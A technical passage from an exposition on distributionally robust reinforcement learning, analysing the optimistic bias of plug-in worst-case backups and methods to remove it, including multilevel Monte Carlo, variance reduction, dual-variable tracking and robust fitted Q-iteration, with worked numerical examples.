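With two draws, both are 0 a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0. Both are 1 another quarter of the time, and the estimate is 1, because a KL adversary cannot put probability on a next state that is not in the sample. The other half of the time, the sample has one of each, and the estimate equals the true value, 0.280. The average estimate is $0.25+0.5\times0.280=0.390$.

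With four draws there are five cases:

| Ones among four draws | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Plug-in estimate | 0 | 0.078 | 0.280 | 0.543 | 1 |

The average is 0.323. Repeating the calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Draws $n$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected plug-in value | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.323 | 0.296 |
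| Excess over the true 0.280 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

The plug-in estimate is too high almost entirely because small samples understate how much the next-state value varies. For a small KL radius, the worst case is approximately the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation. The previous section gave this formula for normally distributed values. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses it for any value function on a finite state space, with an error proportional to $\rho$. In Example B the true standard deviation is 0.5, but the standard deviation within a sample averages 0 for one draw, 0.25 for two and 0.404 for four. With these averages, the formula gives 0.50, 0.39 and 0.32, which match the exact averages of the plug-in estimate to two decimal places.

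### The bias cannot grow with the sample

The excess falls at every step in the table, and convexity guarantees that it never rises. Take $n$ draws and leave out each one in turn. This produces $n$ smaller samples of $n-1$ draws, and the average of their empirical distributions is $\hat P_n$. By convexity,

$$G(\hat P_n)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G\big(\hat P^{(-i)}\big),$$

where $\hat P^{(-i)}$ is the empirical distribution without draw $i$. Each smaller sample is an ordinary sample of size $n-1$. Taking expectations on both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat G_n]\le\mathbb{E}[\hat G_{n-1}]$.

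The argument is standard in stochastic programming, where sample average approximation means replacing an expectation with a sample average and then optimising. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, showed that for minimisation problems the expected optimum of the sampled problem never exceeds the true optimum and never decreases as the sample grows. The plug-in backup instead maximises over dual variables, so its average approaches the true value from above.

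### A single next state

The bias is therefore largest at $n=1$, the usual case in a continuous state space. The empirical distribution then puts probability 1 on the observed next state $s'$, so the plug-in estimator computes the worst case for a system that always moves to $s'$. How much robustness remains depends on the distance used to define the uncertainty set.

A KL ball around $\hat P_1$ contains only $\hat P_1$, so the estimate is $V(s')$ for every radius $\rho$. Fitted Q-iteration with this estimate is therefore the same as ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

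This bias can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent must choose between the action in Example B and a safe action that always leads to a next state worth 0.45. The KL adversary cannot alter a deterministic transition, so the safe action has a robust value of 0.45 and is better than the action in Example B, whose robust value is 0.28. With one draw from each action, the estimates average 0.45 for the safe action and 0.50 for the other, which is the wrong order. With two draws from each, the averages are 0.45 and 0.39, which is the correct order.

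With a total-variation ball and a known infimum $m$ of the value function, the adversary moves probability $\rho$ from $s'$ to the worst state. The estimate is

$$\hat G_1=(1-\rho)V(s')+\rho m.$$

In Example A with $\rho=0.2$ and $m=0$, this averages $0.8\times7.7=6.16$. The nominal expectation is 7.7 and the true worst case is 5.7, so a single draw gives, on average, about three quarters of the intended reduction. However, when $m=0$, the plug-in backup is $r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$, which is the ordinary backup with a smaller discount factor, so it reflects nothing that distinguishes the worst case from a uniform discount. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.2$, the agent would learn exactly what a non-robust agent with a discount factor of 0.72 learns. The formula also needs $m$ from outside the sample. If the learner instead uses the smallest observed value, which here is $V(s')$ itself, the reduction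 disappears, as it does for KL.

A Wasserstein adversary can still move the single observed point. Suppose states lie on an unbounded line and $V$ equals position. The adversary lowers both the estimate and the true expectation by $\rho$, so the plug-in estimate has no bias even at $n=1$. Now suppose the states are confined to the interval from 0 to 1, the next state is either end with probability one half, and $\rho=0.1$. The true worst case is 0.4. The estimate is 0.9 if the draw is 1 and 0 if the draw is 0, so it averages 0.45. This average is too high because the adversary cannot lower a draw of 0, whereas in the true problem it can use its whole budget to move probability down from 1.

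### How quickly the bias shrinks

Levy and colleagues derive upper bounds on the bias for several uncertainty sets. The table below lists these bounds up to constant factors, where $B$ is the range of the values. They measure chi-square divergence with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. In the penalised version, the adversary has no fixed radius but incurs a penalty $\lambda$, set in advance, for each unit of divergence.

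| Adversary | Bound on the bias |
|---|---|
| Average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes (CVaR) | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ |
| Chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ |
| Chi-square penalty with price $\lambda$ | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ |
| Any divergence ball or penalty, if quantiles of $V$ change at rate at most $K$ | $K/n$ |

If the infimum is known, the first bound and the CVaR formula for total variation together give a total-variation bias of at most order $B\sqrt{(1-\rho)/n}$. Levy and colleagues also use examples with two-valued outcomes to show that the first three bounds are the best possible, up to constant or logarithmic factors.

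Whether the bias is of order $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt n$ depends on the shape of the dual objective near its maximum. Sampling changes the slope of this objective by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the true objective curves downward around its maximum, this change moves the best dual variable by a distance that is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. The bias is the gain from this move, which is roughly the slope times the distance and so is of order $1/n$. The proof for the chi-square penalty follows this argument, multiplying a bound on the spread of the slope by a bound on the spread of the dual variable.

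When $V$ takes finitely many values, a total-variation objective is piecewise linear, and one of its pieces can be flat. This happens in a version of Example B that has the same two outcomes but uses a total-variation ball, with 0 as the lowest value anywhere. If $p$ is the probability of the value 1, the dual objective is $(p-\rho)\eta$ for thresholds $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and it declines beyond 1. At $\rho=0.5$ the slope is zero, so all thresholds in this range are optimal and the true worst case is 0. If a sample has even slightly more ones than zeros, the slope becomes positive, the best threshold jumps to 1, and the estimate equals the sample fraction of ones minus 0.5. Samples with more zeros do not compensate, because the estimate cannot fall below 0. The average estimate is 0.25 for one draw, 0.094 for four and 0.020 for a hundred. Halving the bias takes about four times as many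 draws.

If the same ball has $\rho=0.1$ instead, the slope to the left of $\eta=1$ is 0.4, and the objective has a sharp peak there. Sampling moves the peak away from $\eta=1$ only when fewer than a tenth of the draws are ones. For up to ten draws the bias is exactly $0.1/2^n$, which is 0.006 at $n=4$, about a seventh of the KL bias in Example B. So a quantile-like objective does not always produce a large bias. The bias is large when the $(1-\rho)$-quantile falls in a gap between possible values, because a small sampling error then moves the threshold across the whole gap.

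The quantile condition in the last row of the table rules out such gaps by requiring the value of the next state to have positive density everywhere between its minimum and maximum. Levy and colleagues call this a rather strong assumption because it fails for discrete outcomes and for values that form two separate clusters. The next-state values of a robot that either keeps its balance or falls over form two such clusters, even though its state space is continuous. For CVaR, the condition needs to hold only around the relevant quantile.

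Example B has discrete values and so violates the condition, but its KL bias still falls as $1/n$ because the KL dual objective is smooth there. A second-order expansion gives a bias of about $0.11/n$ for large $n$. The bias can fall more slowly than $1/n$ for a KL ball too. At $\rho=\log2$, the radius is just large enough for the adversary in Example B to put all probability on the value 0, and the bias shrinks only slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring $1-e^{-\rho}$ to be at most half the smallest positive probability in the nominal model. For Example B, this allows radii up to about 0.29.

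Even when the bias shrinks at rate $1/n$, its constant can be enormous. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) studies the KL worst case with a fixed penalty $\lambda$, known as entropic risk. In its simulation of an insurer, losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4. At $\lambda=0.5$ the true entropic risk is about 3.27, and the plug-in estimate is still significantly too low with 500 observed losses. The estimator averages $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ over losses $\ell$, so rare large losses dominate it. Here the variance of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is about 200 million times its squared mean. In a discounted problem with bounded rewards, values are bounded, which limits this effect, but a milder form remains when $\lambda$ is small relative to the range of values.

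### Why a small bias still matters

For most sample sizes the bias is smaller than the random error. In Example B with 100 draws, the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.047 and a bias of about 0.001. This is why the bias has little effect on the sample sizes required for finite problems with a simulator. Li and colleagues need a number of draws $n$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, so a bias of order $1/n$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$. When Levy and colleagues trained image classifiers with plug-in estimates from small random batches, the bias was already negligible with batches of 10.

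Those batches all came from one distribution, whereas each state-action pair has its own distribution over next states. A regression across a hundred neighbouring pairs with one next state each averages out random error but does not reduce the bias. If all hundred pairs resemble Example B, the fitted KL value will be close to 0.50. Computing one worst case from the hundred pooled next states would give about 0.28. The order of averaging and optimising therefore matters more than the total number of samples.

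An algorithm that updates its estimates repeatedly faces a similar problem, because averaging over updates reduces the noise but not the bias. Wang and Zhang note that existing robust Q-learning and policy-gradient methods typically control the bias by drawing at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ next states per state in every update, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. A bias of order $1/n$ requires that many samples to fall to order $\varepsilon$. With a simulator, randomising the sample size can also remove the bias.

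### The maximum over next actions

So far we have treated $V$ as known, but in practice it is $\max_b\hat Q(s',b)$, where $\hat Q$ comes from earlier estimates. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates adds another upward bias. Suppose two actions at $s'$ are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 0.6 three quarters of the time and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55. If the same happens at every next state, the worst-case expectation also rises by 0.05, because adding a constant to every value adds it to the worst case.

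Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization (2023)* describes how luck in the sample tends to make the best-looking option seem better than it is. Sadana and colleagues treat this as a second source of bias, in addition to the bias from estimating risk with a finite sample. Drawing more next states from $(s,a)$ does not reduce this bias, because the error lies in $\hat Q$ at the next states. Ordinary Q-learning also has this bias, but not the upward bias in the choice of dual variables.

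The two biases reinforce each other when actions have different amounts of data. Suppose two actions both lead to the outcomes of Example B, and the learner has sampled the first once and the second four times. Their KL estimates average 0.50 and 0.32, although both have a true worst case of 0.28. Half the time the first action gets an estimate of 1, which no estimate for the second can exceed. Taking the maximum therefore favours the action with less data. Under the ordinary backup, both estimates would average 0.5, and the maximum would favour the first only because its estimate is noisier.

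### Two purposes of the radius

The plug-in value can be too optimistic as an estimate of the robust value and still be a cautious estimate of the nominal expectation, which is how much of the literature on robust optimisation presents it. In robust reinforcement learning, the target is the worst case over the ball around $P^\circ$. The radius $\rho$ describes how far the real system may differ from the nominal model and does not depend on the amount of data. When the target is instead the nominal expectation $\mathbb{E}^\circ[V]$, the radius can be used to cover sampling error, by picking $\rho_n$ large enough for the ball around $\hat P_n$ to contain $P^\circ$ with, say, 95 per cent probability. Whenever the ball contains $P^\circ$, the adversary can choose $P^\circ$ itself, so the plug-in value cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}^\circ[V]$ and is therefore a high-probability lower bound on it.

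Iyengar's chi-squared formula for the radius serves this second purpose. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) connects the idea to goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution, and uses this connection to obtain guarantees for finite samples. Such a radius shrinks as data accumulate. In Example B with 100 draws, Iyengar's formula gives a radius of about 0.019. If half the draws are ones, the plug-in value is 0.40, which is safely below the nominal expectation of 0.5 but far above the robust target of 0.28. If the radius is kept at 0.1, the estimate averages close to 0.28 but exceeds the target on roughly half of all datasets.

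A lower bound on the robust target requires a radius that covers both kinds of difference. Total variation and Wasserstein distance satisfy the triangle inequality, so if $\hat P_n$ is within $\epsilon_n$ of $P^\circ$, the ball of radius $\rho+\epsilon_n$ around $\hat P_n$ contains the ball of radius $\rho$ around $P^\circ$. With 100 draws in Example B, a total-variation allowance of $\epsilon_n\approx0.1$ suffices about 95 per cent of the time. For a continuous next-state distribution, this approach fails with total variation, because the distribution's distance from the empirical distribution of any finite sample is 1.

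The KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and enlarging the radius of the KL ball cannot make up for next states missing from the sample. In Example B, four draws all have value 1 with probability 1/16, and the KL plug-in value is then 1 at every radius.

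## Removing the bias when a simulator is available

A learner with a simulator can reduce the plug-in bias by drawing more next states from the same state-action pair, but a fixed number of draws generally leaves some bias. Using a random number of draws can remove it. *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai et al., 2022) was the first paper to use this idea for the worst-case backup, adapting multilevel Monte Carlo, a general technique for estimating nonlinear functions of an expectation.

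### The multilevel estimator

The estimator needs a parameter $g$ between 0 and 1. For one state-action pair, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random level $N$, which equals $n$ with probability $p_n=g(1-g)^n$ for $n=0,1,2,\dots$
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ independent next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in worst case three times by solving the dual problem: on all the draws, on the odd-numbered draws and on the even-numbered draws.
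4. Subtract the average of the two half-sample values from the full-sample value. Call the difference $\Delta_N$.
5. Return $V(s_1')+\Delta_N/p_N$, where $s_1'$ is the first next state drawn.

The base term $V(s_1')$ is the KL plug-in estimate from a single draw. Let $e_n$ be the average plug-in estimate from $2^n$ draws. Each half at level $n$ is an ordinary sample of $2^n$ draws, so $\Delta_n$ averages $e_{n+1}-e_n$. Level $n$ occurs with probability $p_n$, and dividing by $p_n$ cancels that probability:

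$$\mathbb{E}\Big[V(s_1')+\frac{\Delta_N}{p_N}\Big]=e_0+\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}p_n\,\frac{e_{n+1}-e_n}{p_n}=e_0+(e_1-e_0)+(e_2-e_1)+\cdots=\lim_{n\to\infty}e_n.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the limit of the plug-in estimate's expected value as the sample grows. That limit is the true worst case, so the estimator is unbiased even though each run uses finitely many draws.

In Example B, the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the true KL worst case is 0.280. The plug-in averages for 1, 2, 4 and 8 draws are 0.500, 0.390, 0.323 and 0.296, so levels 0, 1 and 2 contribute $-0.110$, $-0.067$ and $-0.027$, and the higher levels contribute the remaining $-0.016$. With $g=5/8$, level 0 occurs with probability 0.625 and uses two draws. If both draws have the same value, the correction is zero. If they differ, the plug-in value is 0.280 for the pair and averages 0.5 over the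 two single draws, so the correction is $-0.220/0.625=-0.352$. The estimator then returns 0.648 if the first draw was 1 and $-0.352$ if it was 0. A single estimate can therefore lie well outside the range of possible values, although the estimates are correct on average.

### Choosing the parameter

The parameter $g$ controls how often the estimator uses large samples. The expected number of draws is

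$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty g(1-g)^n\,2^{n+1}=\frac{2g}{2g-1}\qquad\text{if } g>\tfrac12,$$

and it is infinite if $g\le\tfrac12$, because the sample size then doubles from level to level at least as fast as the probability falls.

Keeping the variance finite puts an upper limit on $g$. When the dual objective is smooth and curved at its maximum, $\Delta_n$ is of order $2^{-n}$, so its square is of order $4^{-n}$. Dividing by $p_n$ gives rare levels more weight, so level $n$ adds a term of order $4^{-n}/(1-g)^n$ to the variance. The sum of these terms is finite only if $g<\tfrac34$.

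Liu and colleagues chose $g$ below $\tfrac12$ and proved that the estimator is unbiased with finite variance and that Q-learning with it converges to the robust value, but each update needs infinitely many draws in expectation. Wang and colleagues made the expected number finite by taking $g$ between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$. In their analysis, $g\approx0.646$ gives the best trade-off between the number of samples and variance, and they use $5/8$ for convenience. With $5/8$, each estimate needs five next states in expectation, plus five rewards if the adversary can also change the reward distribution. In Example B, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the value of a single next state.

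Liu and colleagues' own experiment already pointed towards larger values of $g$. They simulated a shop that holds up to 10 items, with uniformly distributed demand, a discount factor of 0.9 and a KL radius of 1. They ran the algorithm five times for each $g$, stopping once an update changed no value by more than 0.05:

| $g$ | Average iterations | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1,870 | 2,959,000 |
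| 0.499 | 1,815 | 2,399,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,865 | 2,479,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,865 | 821,000 |

All four settings led to the same policy, which restocks to 7 items when at most 4 are left, while the non-robust policy restocks to 8 when at most 2 are left. The convergence theorem did not cover $g=0.6$, but that setting needed about a third as many samples. The sample counts for smaller $g$ are finite because a finite run reaches only finitely many levels. In longer runs, they would tend to grow faster than the number of iterations.

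The range of $g$ between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$ relies on the dual objective being smooth. In the total-variation version of Example B with $\rho=0.5$, the objective has a flat piece and $\Delta_n$ is only of order $2^{-n/2}$. Finite variance then requires $g<\tfrac12$ and a finite expected number of samples requires $g>\tfrac12$, so no value of $g$ gives both. Wang and colleagues rule out such failures by placing a limit on the KL radius that shrinks as the smallest positive probability shrinks.

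### The sample bound and continuous next states

Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive probability of any next state or reward in the nominal model. To learn the robust value to within $\varepsilon$, Wang and colleagues need an expected number of samples of at most order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,p_{\min}^6\,\rho^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for finite sets of $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. This was the first finite sample bound for a robust method that does not estimate the transition model.

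Some dependence on $p_{\min}$ is unavoidable for KL balls. The adversary can move a lot of probability to a rare, bad next state, so the learner has to observe that state, which takes about $1/p_{\min}$ draws. The sixth power probably comes more from the proof than from the problem, and Wang and colleagues expect that the bound can be improved.

When next states have a density, each state has probability zero and the bound is not finite. Dividing the state space into cells does not help. In one dimension, halving the width of every cell doubles the number of states and roughly halves $p_{\min}$, so the bound grows by a factor of $2\times2^6=128$. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $128^d$. The condition on the radius also becomes stricter with each refinement and eventually excludes any fixed $\rho$.

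The estimator itself does not use $p_{\min}$ or a table. If a simulator can be reset to an exact continuous state, the multilevel estimate can serve as an unbiased regression target in fitted Q-iteration. A learned transition model could also supply the draws, but the ball would then be centred on the learned model instead of the true nominal one. None of the theorems above covers this use, and a rare level can require many draws. With $g=5/8$, about one estimate in 216 is at level 5, where it uses 64 draws and multiplies the difference $\Delta_5$ by 216.

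The simulations suggest that the method needs fewer samples than its bound implies. Wang and colleagues averaged 200 runs with a radius of 0.1 on a problem with four states and two actions, designed to be hard for ordinary Q-learning. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of iterations, as the theory predicts. At a fixed number of iterations, the error grew roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which corresponds to a sample requirement of order $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, compared with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ in the bound.

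They also compared their choice of $g$ with that of Liu and colleagues on an inventory problem with up to 7 items, a discount factor of 0.7 and a radius of 0.5, using 300 runs. Their choice needed fewer samples at every level of error, and the number of samples varied much less. The smallest transition probability in this problem is $1/8$, so the theorem allows radii only up to about 0.065. The result at 0.5 therefore supports their conjecture that the radius condition is unnecessary.

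### Accepting a small bias

An unbiased estimate is unnecessary if the learner needs only accuracy $\varepsilon$. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, return to the plug-in estimator with a fixed batch of draws for every pair, large enough to control the bias. Their second algorithm adds variance reduction. It estimates the backup of a fixed reference function once from a large batch, then uses smaller batches to estimate only how the backup of the current $Q$ differs from it. Both backups use the same draws, so most of the noise cancels when the two functions are close.

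The bounds below omit the common factor $|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$, constants and logarithms. The last column evaluates them at $\gamma=0.9$, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$.

| Method | Remaining factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Q-learning | $(1-\gamma)^{-5}p_{\min}^{-6}\rho^{-4}$ | $1.6\times10^{16}$ |
| Fixed batches | $(1-\gamma)^{-5}p_{\min}^{-3}$ | $10^8$ |
| Fixed batches with variance reduction | $(1-\gamma)^{-4}p_{\min}^{-3}$ | $10^7$ |

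Only the multilevel bound grows without limit as the radius shrinks. This growth is misleading, because at radius zero the problem is ordinary Q-learning, which needs no unusual amount of data. The two newer bounds correctly stay finite, but they assume an adversary of limited power, apply only to finite tables and still contain $p_{\min}$. Both algorithms need a simulator that provides a batch for every pair at every update.

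Truncated multilevel schemes keep the random level but set a maximum $L$. The telescoping sum then stops early, so the estimate has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from $2^{L+1}$ draws. With $L=9$ and level probabilities that halve at each step, a truncated estimate uses about 10 draws on average and never more than 1,024. In Example B its bias is about 0.0001. Truncation also helps with the flat total-variation objective, where each level adds about the same amount to the variance and to the expected number of draws, so both grow only in proportion to $L$.

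Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, argue that truncation still requires too many samples. They study the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum, again with finite tables and a simulator. In their analysis, a truncated scheme needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. However, this figure uses the maximum number of draws per estimate rather than the much smaller average, and their comparison table lists two truncated methods from 2025 whose sample complexity scales as $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

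Their alternative combines plug-in estimates from samples of different sizes, weighted so that the leading bias terms cancel. In the simplest case, the learner doubles the estimate from $2n$ draws and subtracts the estimate from $n$ draws, which removes a bias proportional to $1/n$. For samples of four and eight in Example B, the result averages $2\times0.296-0.323\approx0.27$, which is 0.01 too low, whereas the estimate from eight draws alone averages 0.016 too high. Using more sample sizes cancels more terms, and Roch and colleagues derive a sample requirement close to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for KL and chi-square balls.

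For the KL result, Roch and colleagues apply the weights separately at each $\lambda$ on a grid and then take the largest corrected estimate. Taking the largest brings back an upward bias, of order $1/n$ near a smooth maximum. Their stated bias bound has terms for the grid spacing and for the bias left at each $\lambda$, but none for choosing the largest estimate.

### Tracking the dual variable

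All the methods so far draw several next states from a state-action pair and solve the dual problem for that batch. A learner can instead store an estimate of the dual variable for each pair and adjust it slightly after every transition. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) does this without a simulator, using one next state at a time from a single trajectory.

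Their method covers a family of divergences that includes chi-square, with KL as a limiting case. For chi-square, measured with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, eliminating $\lambda$ leaves

$$\sup_\eta\Big\{\eta-c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+^2\big]}\Big\},\qquad c=\sqrt{1+2\rho}.$$

The square root is outside the expectation, so the plug-in estimate from a single draw is again $V(s')$. Liang and colleagues therefore keep two running averages for each pair, $Z_1$ of $(\eta-V(s'))_+^2$ and $Z_2$ of $(\eta-V(s'))_+$, and take the square root of $Z_1$. The slope of the dual objective is $1-cZ_2/\sqrt{Z_1}$, and after each visit the algorithm moves $\eta$ a small step up this slope. It then moves $Q$ a smaller step towards $r+\gamma(\eta-c\sqrt{Z_1})$.

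The three speeds have to differ. In the experiments, the step sizes shrink roughly as $t^{-0.6}$ for the averages, $t^{-0.8}$ for $\eta$ and $t^{-1}$ for $Q$, where $t$ counts the steps. Eventually, the averages nearly settle for the current $\eta$ before $\eta$ changes much, and $\eta$ nearly settles for the current $Q$ before $Q$ changes much. In Example B with a chi-square radius of 0.1, the averages settle at $Z_1=1.5$ and $Z_2\approx1.118$, and the threshold settles at $\eta\approx1.618$. The estimate then equals the chi-square worst case, 0.276.

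Liang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the robust value in finite problems, but they give no rate. They tested it on a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal beside water while wind pushes it in a random direction with probability 0.5. Each of 100 runs had 3 million training steps. With this method, the estimate approached the exact robust value about as fast as with a method that estimates the whole transition model, while Liu and colleagues' multilevel method converged more slowly and remained far from the exact value. When the wind probability rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, the policy trained with $\rho=1$ scored highest, and at 0.9 the policy trained with $\rho=1.5$ did. The robust policies also scored higher than the non-robust one at the original probability of 0.5. No policy can have a higher expected discounted return there than an optimal non-robust policy, so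 either the non-robust policy was not fully trained or the test measured something else.

In a continuous state space, the same state-action pair is never sampled twice, so a running average for each pair would contain only one sample. Liang and colleagues' deep-learning version drops the running averages and uses neural networks for $Q$ and $\eta$. It performed about as well as other robust methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, when they added random actions or weakened the engines. They acknowledge that the $\eta$ it learns may not be optimal and expect this to make the targets too low.

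Dropping the averages can also shift the estimate in the opposite direction, toward the nominal value. If the algorithm applies the square root to each record separately, the objective becomes the nominal average of $\eta-c(\eta-V(s'))_+$. In Example B its maximum is 0.452, much closer to the nominal value of 0.5 than to the worst case of 0.276. Good performance on the control tasks therefore does not show that the network has learned the robust value for the stated radius.

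Wang and Zhang avoid searching for a dual variable by replacing the KL worst case with its small-radius approximation, the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation. Their algorithm tracks the averages of $V(s')$ and $V(s')^2$ with larger steps and uses them to update $Q$ with smaller steps. Each update uses only one next state per pair, but a simulator must supply one for every pair. In Example B the approximation gives 0.276, while the exact KL value is 0.280. The approximate value matches the chi-square value above because the formula is exact for chi-square balls as long as the adversary does not need negative probabilities.

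They prove that the error of the learned value shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates and is asymptotically normal, provided the best action in each state is unique. This makes approximate confidence intervals possible in principle. However, the algorithm converges to the fixed point of the approximate backup, which can differ from the robust value by up to $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of the learned values. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, this bound is 90 per cent of the range. The proof also requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ limits the radius $\rho$ to about 0.006.

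In an inventory simulation with $\gamma=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, slightly outside this limit, the fitted rate was $n^{-0.49}$, close to the predicted $n^{-0.5}$. Over 1,000 runs of 20,000 updates, the theoretical 95 per cent region for two state-action pairs contained 92.8 per cent of the results. Wang and Zhang leave the extension to a single trajectory for future work.

The proof covers only finite tables, but the two quantities it tracks are expectations under the nominal model. In a continuous problem, a learner could estimate both by regression across neighbouring state-action pairs and then take the square root, without drawing a second next state from any pair. The optimal dual variable also depends on the pair, so the learner could fit it as a function too.

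## Robust fitted Q-iteration: learning the dual variable as a function

For a total-variation ball, the best dual variable is a threshold $\eta$ on next-state values, and each state-action pair has its own. Panaganti and colleagues fit all these thresholds together as one function $g(s,a)$, called a dual function, and use it inside fitted Q-iteration. They call the method robust fitted Q-iteration. Their fail-state assumption sets the lowest value to 0, so the worst-case expectation is

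$$\inf_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\eta-\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a dataset of a million records, solving this pair by pair would require a million small optimisation problems per round. In a continuous space, each problem would also have only one sampled next state.

### Exchanging the minimum and the average

Let $h(s,a,\eta)=\mathbb{E}^\circ[(\eta-V(s'))_+]-(1-\rho)\eta$ be the dual objective with its sign reversed, so that the best threshold minimises $h$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The central step is the identity

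$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[h(s,a,g(s,a))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[\min_\eta h(s,a,\eta)\Big].$$

The left side is at least as large as the right, because $g(s,a)$ is only one of the thresholds available at each state-action pair. The two sides are equal because the value of $g$ can be chosen separately at each pair, so $g$ can take the best threshold at every pair.

In a continuous space, the function assembled from all these separate minimisers must also be regular enough to have an expectation. Panaganti and colleagues obtain this from a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets, which requires $h$ to be continuous in $\eta$ and measurable in $(s,a)$. The set of allowed functions must also be decomposable, meaning that replacing an allowed function's values on any region of pairs with other bounded values gives another allowed function. The set of all integrable functions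 is decomposable, but the set of neural networks of a fixed size is not, so restricting $g$ to such networks can leave a gap between the two sides.

The theorem also states that a minimising $g$ equals a best threshold at almost every pair under $\mu$. The loss does not restrict $g$ at pairs that the data never cover.

The left side is now a single expectation over complete records:

$$L(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(g(s,a)-V(s'))_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)\big].$$

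For any fixed $g$, the average of this expression over the dataset is an unbiased estimate of $L(g)$, even if each pair has only one next state. The one-variable KL dual lacks this property because it takes the logarithm of an average over next states before averaging over pairs.

### How neighbouring pairs share information

Apart from a term that does not involve $g$, this is the quantile regression loss, which fits a quantile of the target the way least squares fits its mean. The best threshold is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile, so when $\rho=0.2$ the function $g$ estimates the 80th percentile of the next-state value at each pair.

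A single next state is not enough to estimate a percentile of $V(s')$, but a hundred records from nearby state-action pairs can be, provided $g$ varies slowly enough that they jointly determine its level. If $g$ could take a separate value at every record, the loss would be smallest at $g(s_i,a_i)=V(s_i')$. The estimated backup would then be $r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$, which is the plug-in estimate from a single draw and has the same upward bias. Interchanging the minimum and the average therefore removes the bias only if $g$ is restricted.

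### The algorithm

Panaganti and colleagues start from $Q_0=0$. Round $k$ has three steps:

1. Compute $V_k(s')=\max_b Q_k(s',b)$ for every record, and choose the $g_k$ that minimises the average of $(g(s_i,a_i)-V_k(s_i'))_+-(1-\rho)g(s_i,a_i)$.
2. Build the target $y_i=r_i-\gamma\,(g_k(s_i,a_i)-V_k(s_i'))_++\gamma(1-\rho)\,g_k(s_i,a_i)$ for every record.
3. Fit $Q_{k+1}$ to the targets by least squares, with $(s_i,a_i)$ as inputs.

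After $K$ rounds, the policy chooses the action with the highest $Q_K(s,a)$. The method differs from ordinary fitted Q-iteration only in the quantile regression and the changed target. For any $g$ chosen without reference to the sampled next states, the target's conditional expectation is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the dual objective at $g$.

Example C shows one update with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.2$. States lie between 0 and 1, there is only one action, and the reward equals the state. From state $s$, the value of the next state under the current $Q$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and $10s$. The data contain five records, each from a different state, and the dual function has the form $g(s)=cs$.

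| State $s$ | Next-state value | Fitted threshold | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.416 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.384 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.832 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.440 |

We find $c$ by adding up the states $s$ of all records whose next-state value lies below $cs$. The total loss is smallest at the $c$ where this sum passes 2.4, which is 0.8 times the sum of all five states. The sum is 1.8 just below $c=7$ and 2.6 just above it, so $c=7$. With only five records, the fitted threshold $7s$ is already fairly close to the true 80th percentile, $8s$.

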